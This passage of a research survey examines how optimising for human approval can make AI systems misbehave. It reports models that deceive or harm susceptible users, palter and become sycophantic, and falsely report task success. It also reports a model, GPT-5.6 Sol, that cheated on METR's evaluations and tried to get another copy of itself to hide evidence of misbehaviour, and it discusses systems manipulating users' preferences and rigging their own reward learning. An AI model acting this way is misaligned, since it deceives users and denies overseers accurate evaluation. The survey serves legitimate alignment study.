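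This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users were susceptible and a model misbehaved with all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. A standard benchmark may do worse, since its prompts need not resemble those users' messages. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and its scores did not differ from the original model's.

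They also tried two repairs. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations it stopped the false reports of success, but the model then learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings. The rule against moving more than 50 kilograms failed in much the same way with the cauldron-filling agent.

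Nobody knows how well these simulated users represent real ones. Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into the users' instructions, and they concede that the conversations about risky choices are unrealistic. Running the same experiment on real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. Their result still shows that raters who are good on average provide little protection if the model can tell them apart.

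### Satisfied customers, false claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured both satisfaction and truthfulness. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth. In the paper's simulated marketplace, a customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. Each of the 1,200 scenarios has three versions, in which the assistant knows that the cheapest product has the feature, knows that it lacks the feature, or has no information about whether it does.

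The table shows how often a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Said yes before RLHF | Said yes after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

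The three situations were equally common. The assistant's information supported 73% of its positive answers before training and only 39% after. Meanwhile, the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

The model may have become confused about the products, or it may have stopped reporting what it believed. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and took the probability of its answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. An honest model has an index near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because a liar's claims also depend on what it believes. An index near 1 means that the claims are nearly uncorrelated with the beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped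 reporting what it believed.

The researchers also used another language model to label misleading language in the answers. After training, paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, increased the most, by 57.8%, and its estimated harm to people's purchasing decisions nearly doubled. On two other sets of questions, misleading language increased by only about 4–10%.

These labels are weaker evidence than the product claims, because whether a product has a feature is a matter of record. When Liang and colleagues asked people to apply the same labels, agreement between them was at most 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labelling model matched the majority in 70–90% of cases, but this is weak evidence that its labels are right, since the people barely agreed with each other.

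### When agreement earns more than correction

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it more narrowly as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed, and derives the conditions under which RLHF makes it more common.

In their model, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let *p* be the probability that the starting model agrees with the false belief. Let *m₁* be the average of e^(β*r*) over the answers that agree, and *m₀* the average over those that correct the user. After training, the probability of agreement is

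*pm₁* / (*pm₁* + (1 − *p*)*m₀*)

Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic exactly when *m₁* is larger than *m₀*. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing answers earn 1 more than corrections. The rate of agreement rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If agreeing answers earn 1 less instead, the rate falls to 3% when β is 2. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would reach only 7% when β is 2, even if agreeing answers earned 1 more.

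Light and heavy optimisation can also have opposite effects on sycophancy. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10% earn 5. Agreement earns less on average, so light training, with β at 0.1, lowers its rate from 20% to 19.4%. At β = 1, the agreeing answers that earn 5 become much more common, and the rate rises to 59%. A developer who tested only the light version would conclude that the training reduced sycophancy.

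The learned reward gets its bias towards agreement from the raters, but a majority preference for agreement doesn't always produce that bias. Under light optimisation, the bias depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds are slightly negative, however, so the learned reward favours correction.

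Shapira and colleagues then looked for this bias in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward. Picking the highest-reward answer from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the paper as evidence that RLHF does not amplify sycophancy uniformly and that the effect depends on bias in the comparisons.

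Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy begins with RLHF. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier work found sycophancy in models that had not yet had RLHF, but the finding did not hold for OpenAI's base models. The formula is compatible with either result because it describes how training changes a tendency the starting model already has to some degree.

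To stop the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting (1/β) log(*m₁*/*m₀*) from the reward of answers that agree with the user whenever *m₁* exceeds *m₀*. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents sycophancy from rising, but they have not tested it in training. The correction would require a reliable detector of agreement, whose errors an optimiser could exploit, and a way to tell which of the user's beliefs are false.

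Shapira and colleagues' theory also leads them to conjecture that ratings from the users who wrote the prompts, such as a thumbs up in a chat window, produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people. Raters may favour answers that match their own opinions, and a user who rates the answer to their own prompt is certain to share the misconception behind it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

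OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to the reward signals for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company describes what followed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

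The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.

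The episode is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would be. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the changes. But the episode involved real users of a commercial product. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence from paid evaluators, accept that optimising for user feedback has led a production system to mislead people.

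### A score that depends on how cheating counts

An automatic test can become uninformative in the same way as a human rating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

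| How METR scored the detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same attempts. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, because any cheating attempt it missed could count as a success. METR instead judged the model's abilities from other benchmark results and the general trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

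OpenAI had a right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), a co-author of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), writes that OpenAI agents involved in a hacking incident that July were similarly preoccupied with an evaluation's scorer.

### What the models learned

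Poor evaluation is the simplest explanation for these results, but it doesn't seem to account for all of them. In the reading task, giving evaluators more information removed the effect, at least for the reward model, which fits this explanation. But in the therapy conversations, 98% of the users gave sound ratings and the model still learned to harm the other 2%. ChatGPT's users may also have reported accurately that they liked the answers, and more careful ratings would not help if people prefer agreement.

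Mistaken ratings explain why wrong answers were rewarded, but not what the model learned from the reward. It may have learned habits, such as reassuring people who sound anxious. It would then probably keep reassuring them even when this no longer brought approval, and have no special skill at pleasing an unfamiliar kind of judge. If it instead learned to pursue approval, it would probably try to work out what a new judge wants, correct the user whenever the judge prefers that, and behave differently when it expects nobody to judge the result.

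Habits seem to be enough to explain the behaviour of the small models in these experiments. When Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-reward answer from a larger sample, sycophancy rose on the affected prompts although the model had not changed, so the rise could not have come from a newly learned goal. Habits could also explain the targeting of vulnerable users, even though it looks more deliberate, because the background information identified those users throughout training and a model can learn a different habit for each cue.

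Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning that their trained model wrote before answering. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but warn that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model. This is weak evidence against deliberate deception, but the detector may have missed it.

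The case for deliberate pursuit is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Fixed habits of phrasing would not easily produce this behaviour. But the model was pursuing a test score, and METR's evaluation does not show which part of its training was responsible.

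A fall in detected cheating after further training is good news if cheating is a habit, but if the model is pursuing the score, it could mean that the model has become better at avoiding detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and said it could become more concerned about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour.

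## Whether human values hold still while they are being learned

A faulty program remains faulty even if a model defends it persuasively, so experimenters can measure how far human approval has drifted from the truth. What people want may be less stable. A system that changes what someone wants can get a better evaluation without deceiving them about the result, because the result meets their new standard.

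Brief conversations can shift moral judgements, at least slightly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four of these scenarios, each participant talked to a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and for another four, to one that kept to other subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when the rating was above 5, for strictness when it was below, and in a random direction when it was exactly 5.

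Among the 47 participants who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 whom it also pushed towards strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings in the control condition did not change significantly.

Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing and likeable, and Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. That doesn't quite follow, since people can notice persuasion without finding it unusually convincing. The chatbot also pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, unless they were already there. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, which might explain the change, although a separate analysis reportedly ruled this out. A new rating may also reflect a new belief about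 the manager's situation rather than a change in the participant's values.

Even so, the result makes it harder to treat people's preferences as something a system merely observes. If preferences depend on how the system operates, "satisfying revealed preferences shapes people rather than serving them", as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) puts it.

### A standard that the system can change

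In a Markov decision process, the usual model behind reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly chooses an action *a* in a state *s*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward function stays the same throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. Its Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a person's cognitive state θ, which covers everything about them that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as *s*, and each θ has its own reward function *R(s, a; θ)*.

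A system that maximises approval in the moment adds up the rewards the person would give at each step *t*:

Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*; θ*ₜ*)

Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to doing this, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His rating of each action depends on his current state.

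| Bob's state | Rating if the system shows conspiracy theories | Rating if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20, while influencing him earns −100 and then 100, for a total of 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and influencing him earns 100. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H* and influencing him earns 100*H* − 200, so a system that looks more than two steps ahead always influences him.

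Over ten steps this policy scores 800, but natural Bob would give it −1,000 because he objects to conspiracy theories even in a future where he has come to like them. Influenced Bob would give −1,000 to doing nothing for ten steps. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

Saying that the system should convert Bob because 800 is better than 100 assumes that ratings from the two states are on the same scale and that adding them makes sense. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If natural Bob really minded, he might rate a long campaign of influence low enough to outweigh all the later approval, but influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep changing their ratings in response to each other indefinitely.

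Shortening the system's horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait because it gets an immediate click. One that looks further ahead may not, because clickbait makes users trust later recommendations less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons also create an incentive to influence users. In a model with two cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is permanent, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change whenever the long-run average reward after it is higher than the best average without it.

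### Preference lock-in

If we always judge a system by the preferences people had at the start, it seems to gain nothing by changing them. In the formula, θ₀ replaces θ*ₜ*. A system that judges by natural Bob's ratings leaves him alone, as one would hope.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to lose interest, the system influences him to regain it, because it counts only his original ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because Bob will ask to stay a conspiracy theorist if the system has kept him one. A therapy chatbot could similarly lock in unhealthy patterns of thought that a user endorsed at first but would otherwise have come to question.

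Optimising for people's initial preferences does not remove the incentive to change people. The philosopher Derek Parfit described wanting above all to be a poet when he was young. That desire did not depend on his still having it later, but it disappeared as he grew older. In Carroll and colleagues' adaptation, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, but does nothing about it until an AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A system optimising for his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rated every further step at −10.

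Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a slower kind of lock-in, in which personal assistants hold their users to outdated values. In this model, conditions in society change steadily, and people adapt their values to them at a rate *w*. The assistant updates its picture of the user at a rate λ, and its influence pulls the user back towards that picture with strength α. In the long run, the user's values lag behind conditions by

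(α + λ) / (λ*w*) time steps

With the paper's default values of 0.05 for *w* and 0.1 for λ, a person without an assistant lags by 20 steps. An assistant with an α of 0.1 doubles this to 40, and an α of 0.5 raises it to 120. An assistant that learns faster adds less lag. If λ is 0.5 and α is still 0.1, the lag is only 24 steps.

The user has little reason to notice, because the gap between their values and the assistant's estimate of them is 1/λ steps, however strong the pull is. At the default λ, the assistant is 10 steps behind the user whether the user is 40 or 120 steps behind the world. People in the model decide how much to rely on the assistant by how well it agrees with them, so they keep using it.

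Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull towards the past in their model and have not measured it in real users. They also assume that at any time there is an optimal set of values, meaning the set that works best under current conditions. Someone who refused to adapt to an unjust society would therefore count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary, and say that their measure of utility is not an ethical prescription.

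### Eight notions of alignment

Besides the moment-by-moment and initial standards, Carroll and colleagues examine six answers to the question of whose evaluation should count, and find a fault in each.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
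| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Locks preferences in, and can make the later person arbitrarily unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often allows nothing but inaction |
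| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Requires a judgement about which state is correct, and can push people away from that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often allows nothing but inaction |

In their view, standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get a higher rating by changing the rater's mind as they read, for instance through flattery.

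Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every cognitive state that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would be better for one state without being worse for another. Under this rule, a tutor could change a student a great deal if the student would prefer the lessons to no lessons both before and after them. But natural Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, so in his case only inaction qualifies. If only inaction ever qualifies, Carroll and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether to build the system at all.

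The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, as summarised by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In a simplified version of Bob's case, a system judges every step by both sets of ratings, with a fixed weight *p* on influenced Bob and 1 − *p* on natural Bob. Showing conspiracy theories scores 200*p* − 100 per step, and doing nothing scores 10 − 110*p*, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if *p* is above about 0.35. The outcome therefore depends on the weights, and someone has to decide how much influenced Bob's ratings should count before Bob has been influenced.

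### Corruption and growth

The weight could sensibly depend on the kind of change involved, but a DR-MDP doesn't record this. To show why it matters, Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100, or leave her alone, which she rates at 10. Exercise energises her, and she then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. She also wants the trainer to nudge her on future days when she will be too tired to want it.

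Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. But the two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so any rule that uses only these will treat Bob and Diana alike. Under such a rule, either Diana stays on the couch or Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist.

One objection is that the model omits relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could ever include all the relevant information in the learned rewards. Designers would also have to decide which facts make a change good. Diana's case is debatable, since a tired person may have every right to be left alone.

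### What a better-informed self would want

Several philosophers have tried to define a stable target by asking what a person would want if they knew more. Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. For Railton, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want in their actual situation if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning.

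David Lewis defines a value as something that people would desire to desire under ideal conditions, meaning with the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Someone weighing up a life of scholarship, for example, would need to imagine vividly what such a life is like. On Michael Smith's account, what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of them would want them to do in their actual circumstances. The rational version is an adviser rather than an example to copy. If a squash player were calm after losing, he would shake his opponent's hand, but if he is actually furious enough to hit his opponent, his calm self would advise him to leave the court.

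These accounts distinguish Bob's case from Diana's without a list of good outcomes. If Bob knew that the conspiracy theories were false, he presumably wouldn't want to believe them, and if Diana were vividly informed, she might well want the nudge. These accounts also explain how people can be wrong about their own good, which a system that only satisfies expressed preferences cannot allow for.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, applies a similar idea to the goal of a powerful AI. In his example, someone choosing between two boxes picks box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense they want box B, and Yudkowsky calls this their volition. Under his proposal, the AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It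 would act where these extrapolated wishes converge, and people's wishes would also govern how it extrapolated them.

Nobody can put a person into such a state and ask them. A similar theory of moral judgement, developed by the philosopher Roderick Firth in 1952, required an observer who knows and can imagine everything. A system would therefore have to predict the ideal person's answer, just as an AI built to Christiano's definition would have to predict the output of his idealised process.

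David Sobel objects that no single perspective may be able to compare all the lives a person could lead. To know a life vividly, one has to know what it is like from the inside. Someone who remembers being a rock star, for example, cannot experience the life of an Amish woman who has never learned what other lives society offers, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of her experience. Even someone who tried the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, would eventually have to remember them all at once to compare them. How they felt about each life would then depend on who they had become.

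Connie Rosati asks why the wants of a person's informed self should have authority over their actual self. Learning what every possible life is like would change someone's personality as well as their knowledge. The actual self might find the informed self's concerns alien, and having started out as the same person is not enough to make the informed self's advice binding. One could require the informed self to keep the traits that matter most, but then somebody has to decide which traits those are.

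Both objections count against coherent extrapolated volition too. If people's conclusions depend on the order in which they learn things, there is no single answer to what they would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes converge keeps the AI from acting on arbitrary results, but it might leave the AI with little to do. Smith expects fully rational people to agree in the end, which would solve this problem. His critics reply that a perfectly consistent and well-informed tyrant who enjoys cruelty seems possible.

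### Adapted wants and hard choices

Sometimes people come to want less because they can get less. Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences, and worry most about people who have adjusted to poverty or subordination. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take such preferences at face value, because unequal power has shaped what people want from work, care and obedience.

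An optimiser can raise people's measured satisfaction by getting them to want less. Suppose someone wants ten things and has four of them, so 40% of their wants are satisfied. Persuading them to give up five of the others raises this to 80% without giving them anything. But adaptation isn't always a loss. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love painting has also changed their wants to fit what is possible, and few people would call the new preference inauthentic. As with Bob and Diana, the two kinds of adaptation can look the same in a record of what people wanted and how satisfied they were.

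These problems presuppose that there was something definite to learn before the system interfered. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies this for some choices. Two options are on a par when people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone choosing between taking over the family farm and training as a nurse may find that neither seems better. If the two lives were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher nursing salary would settle the matter, but often it wouldn't. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes Chang's description of such options as "in the same neighborhood of value" but very different in kind, and applies the idea to groups whose members disagree about how developers should design an AI system.

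Chang argues that the reasons the world supplies run out in a hard choice, and that people can create new ones by committing to an option. On this view, nursing may become the better choice for someone partly because they have committed to it. Even with perfect knowledge of the person, a value-learning system could not have discovered beforehand that nursing was the better choice, because it was not yet true. Confidently predicting that they would choose nursing would not make it the better choice.

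When options are on a par, a slight change in how a system presents them might tip a person's choice, and the person may then sincerely stand behind the result. Their later endorsement would not reveal a mistake, since neither option was worse to begin with. But a system that did this in thousands of choices could greatly influence the kind of person someone becomes.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) reports Chang's suggestion that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person to decide. The paper objects that this would often defeat the purpose of automation. It also counts more cases as hard choices than Chang does, and holds that picking arbitrarily is permissible in some of them. In any case, handing over the decision gives people control only if the system hasn't already shaped how they see the options.

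### Proposals to govern preference change

Kanwal and Tran would make the development of people's preferences part of what a system has to manage, instead of treating it as a side effect of satisfying them. They argue that interaction with a capable AI will change people whatever its designers intend. The system would still try to improve people's estimated well-being, but only through policies that meet five constraints:

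- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may create between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person may regret the course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far, and how fast, preferences may move from where they would have been under a comparison policy.
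- Epistemic integrity forbids an expected increase in factual error in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

They write some of these as inequalities. For bounded influence, let *D(t)* be the distance between the person's expected preferences at time *t* under the system's policy and under a comparison policy. *D(t)* must never exceed a set maximum, and its sum over time must not exceed a set total. The comparison policy could be minimal interference or, in education, what a human tutor would do.

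A thoroughly converted Bob could pass the test of inner coherence, since his wants, identity and values might all agree. He would also pass reflective endorsement, because only his final preferences count and he is glad he changed. Bounded influence could prevent the conversion if the budget were small, but the same budget might prevent a therapist from helping a patient. Epistemic integrity most clearly distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because Bob acquires false beliefs and Diana need not.

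Kanwal and Tran limit this constraint to factual error and exclude moral disagreement. It would not cover a chatbot that made someone more lenient towards nepotism without misstating any fact. They also accept that limiting departures from the course a person would take unassisted is inadequate when that course includes addiction or discrimination, since an intervention might then increase the person's agency. They present the constraints as one possible set, leave the measures and limits for others to specify, and concede that a system still needs a standard for judging which changes are improvements.

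### Testing whether influence is legitimate

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a working test for harmful influence in real conversations. Its instructions for classifying chat transcripts count an AI's effect on a user's value judgements as distortion if the user does not endorse the shift or if it conflicts with their authentic values. They also count some shifts as appropriate, because people learn and refine their values through reflection and dialogue. This guidance is reasonable, but an influenced person may endorse the influence, as Bob does, and most of the problem is deciding which of someone's values are authentic.

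A more promising approach is to judge how a change came about without judging where it led. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people evaluate changes in their own preferences directly, which their model does not yet allow. Combining this with epistemic integrity gives a test that doesn't require deciding which outcomes are good. Influence would be legitimate if it introduced no false beliefs, if the person understood and accepted it beforehand, and if they still accepted it afterwards, knowing fully how it had worked.

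The test handles the main cases fairly well. Bob would have refused beforehand, and Derek regrets his new life afterwards. The participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment did not know that the chatbot was instructed to change their ratings. Diana's nudge passes if she agreed to it on an earlier day when she was rested, although the test needs another rule about whether she can withdraw her consent when tired.

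However, the test would also rule out some changes that most people consider moral progress. A man brought up to despise his neighbours might refuse beforehand any conversation that could make him respect them, yet be grateful afterwards if he had one. Exempting him, but not Bob, from the requirement of prior consent means judging that respect is better than contempt.

A strong optimiser could also pass the test by choosing which true things to tell a person. Suppose there are twenty accurate considerations on each side of a moral question, and the person has time for ten. A system could choose ten that favour one side, or put them in the most persuasive order, without stating anything false. The person could agree to hear them and remain satisfied afterwards. Telling the person about the selection might not be enough, since Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants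 shifted people's attitudes even when people were explicitly warned. To call the selection unfair, an inspector has to say which considerations deserved the person's attention, and that depends partly on what matters.

A process test therefore needs some view of what is good, but much less than a complete theory of value. People can agree that lying to someone or secretly trying to change their convictions is wrong while disagreeing about what the person should end up believing. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a settled theory of how to treat someone whose preferences are changing.

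## Learning rules that the learner cannot steer

A strong optimiser can defeat a test for legitimate influence by finding a single bad attempt that passes. Designers could instead remove the system's incentive to influence people. A system that learns its goal from an inspector gains from influencing the inspector only if this changes the goal it ends up with. If the goal depended entirely on facts that the system could discover but not change, the system would gain nothing by flattering the inspector.

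In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out which learning processes the learner cannot steer. Their agents learn a goal while pursuing it, so a person's answer both tells the agent what to do and affects how high it can score. This gives the agent a motive to influence the answer.

### Banker or doctor

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Each goal is a reward function, which gives a number to everything that could happen. The banker goal is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1. A child who maximises reward would therefore rather hear "banker". Whether the child can make this happen depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

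| What the child expects | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Uninfluenceable |

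In the first case, the child picks a goal by picking a parent, and gets 10 instead of 1 by asking the mother. A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can change the goal it will have on average. To make this exact, let *P(h | π)* be the probability that a policy π leads to a complete history *h* of actions and observations, and let *P(R | h)* be the probability that the process gives to goal *R* after that history. The process is unriggable if the average goal

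Σ *P(h | π)* × *P(R | h)* × *R*

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point onwards. The sum runs over all histories and goals. In the second and third cases, the average is half the banker goal plus half the doctor goal, whichever parent the child asks.

A process is uninfluenceable if the goal is a fact about the environment that the learner can discover but not change. There must be a rule that gives each possible environment μ its own probabilities for the goals, and the learner may use its history only to work out which environment it is in:

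*P(R | h)* = Σ *P(R | μ)* × *P(μ | h)*

When the parents are certain to agree, their shared opinion is such a fact, and either parent can reveal it. But no rule of this kind exists if they may disagree. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker goal, so banker would have to be the correct goal. But a child who asks the father in that same world becomes certain of the doctor goal, so doctor would have to be correct too.

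The child follows the same rule in all three cases, which is to do what the chosen parent says. Developers therefore can't tell from a learning rule alone whether a system can rig it. They also need to know what the system expects people to say. If the child could find out beforehand how each parent would answer, the child would be back in the first case.

A riggable process can even make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the score by 1 whichever goal the child ends up with. Asking the father then scores higher on both the banker goal (10 against 9) and the doctor goal (1 against 0). The child in the first case still asks the mother, because that leads to the banker goal and a score of 9, whereas asking the father leads to the doctor goal and a score of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a certain loss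 of this kind, but every riggable process does so under some relabelling of its goals.

### An unriggable process that still goes wrong

Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can change this goal to having the other side win, without changing which side it will play. Whether or not it does so, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable.

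The agent makes the swap anyway because its goal is then to lose, which is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, an agent that tries to win might succeed half the time, while one that tries to lose could succeed nearly always. Unriggability keeps the average goal the same, but the agent can still gain by changing which goal it has in which situation.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a large enough set of possible environments, that gives the same average goal after every history. An agent's best policy depends only on these averages, so both processes lead to the same behaviour.

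The construction can produce strange goals. Let *R_B* be the banker goal and *R_D* the doctor goal, and suppose again that the parents answer independently. In the uninfluenceable version, the correct goal is 1.5*R_B* − 0.5*R_D* if both parents would say banker, and 0.5*R_B* + 0.5*R_D* if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks these two worlds are equally likely, and the average of their goals is *R_B*.

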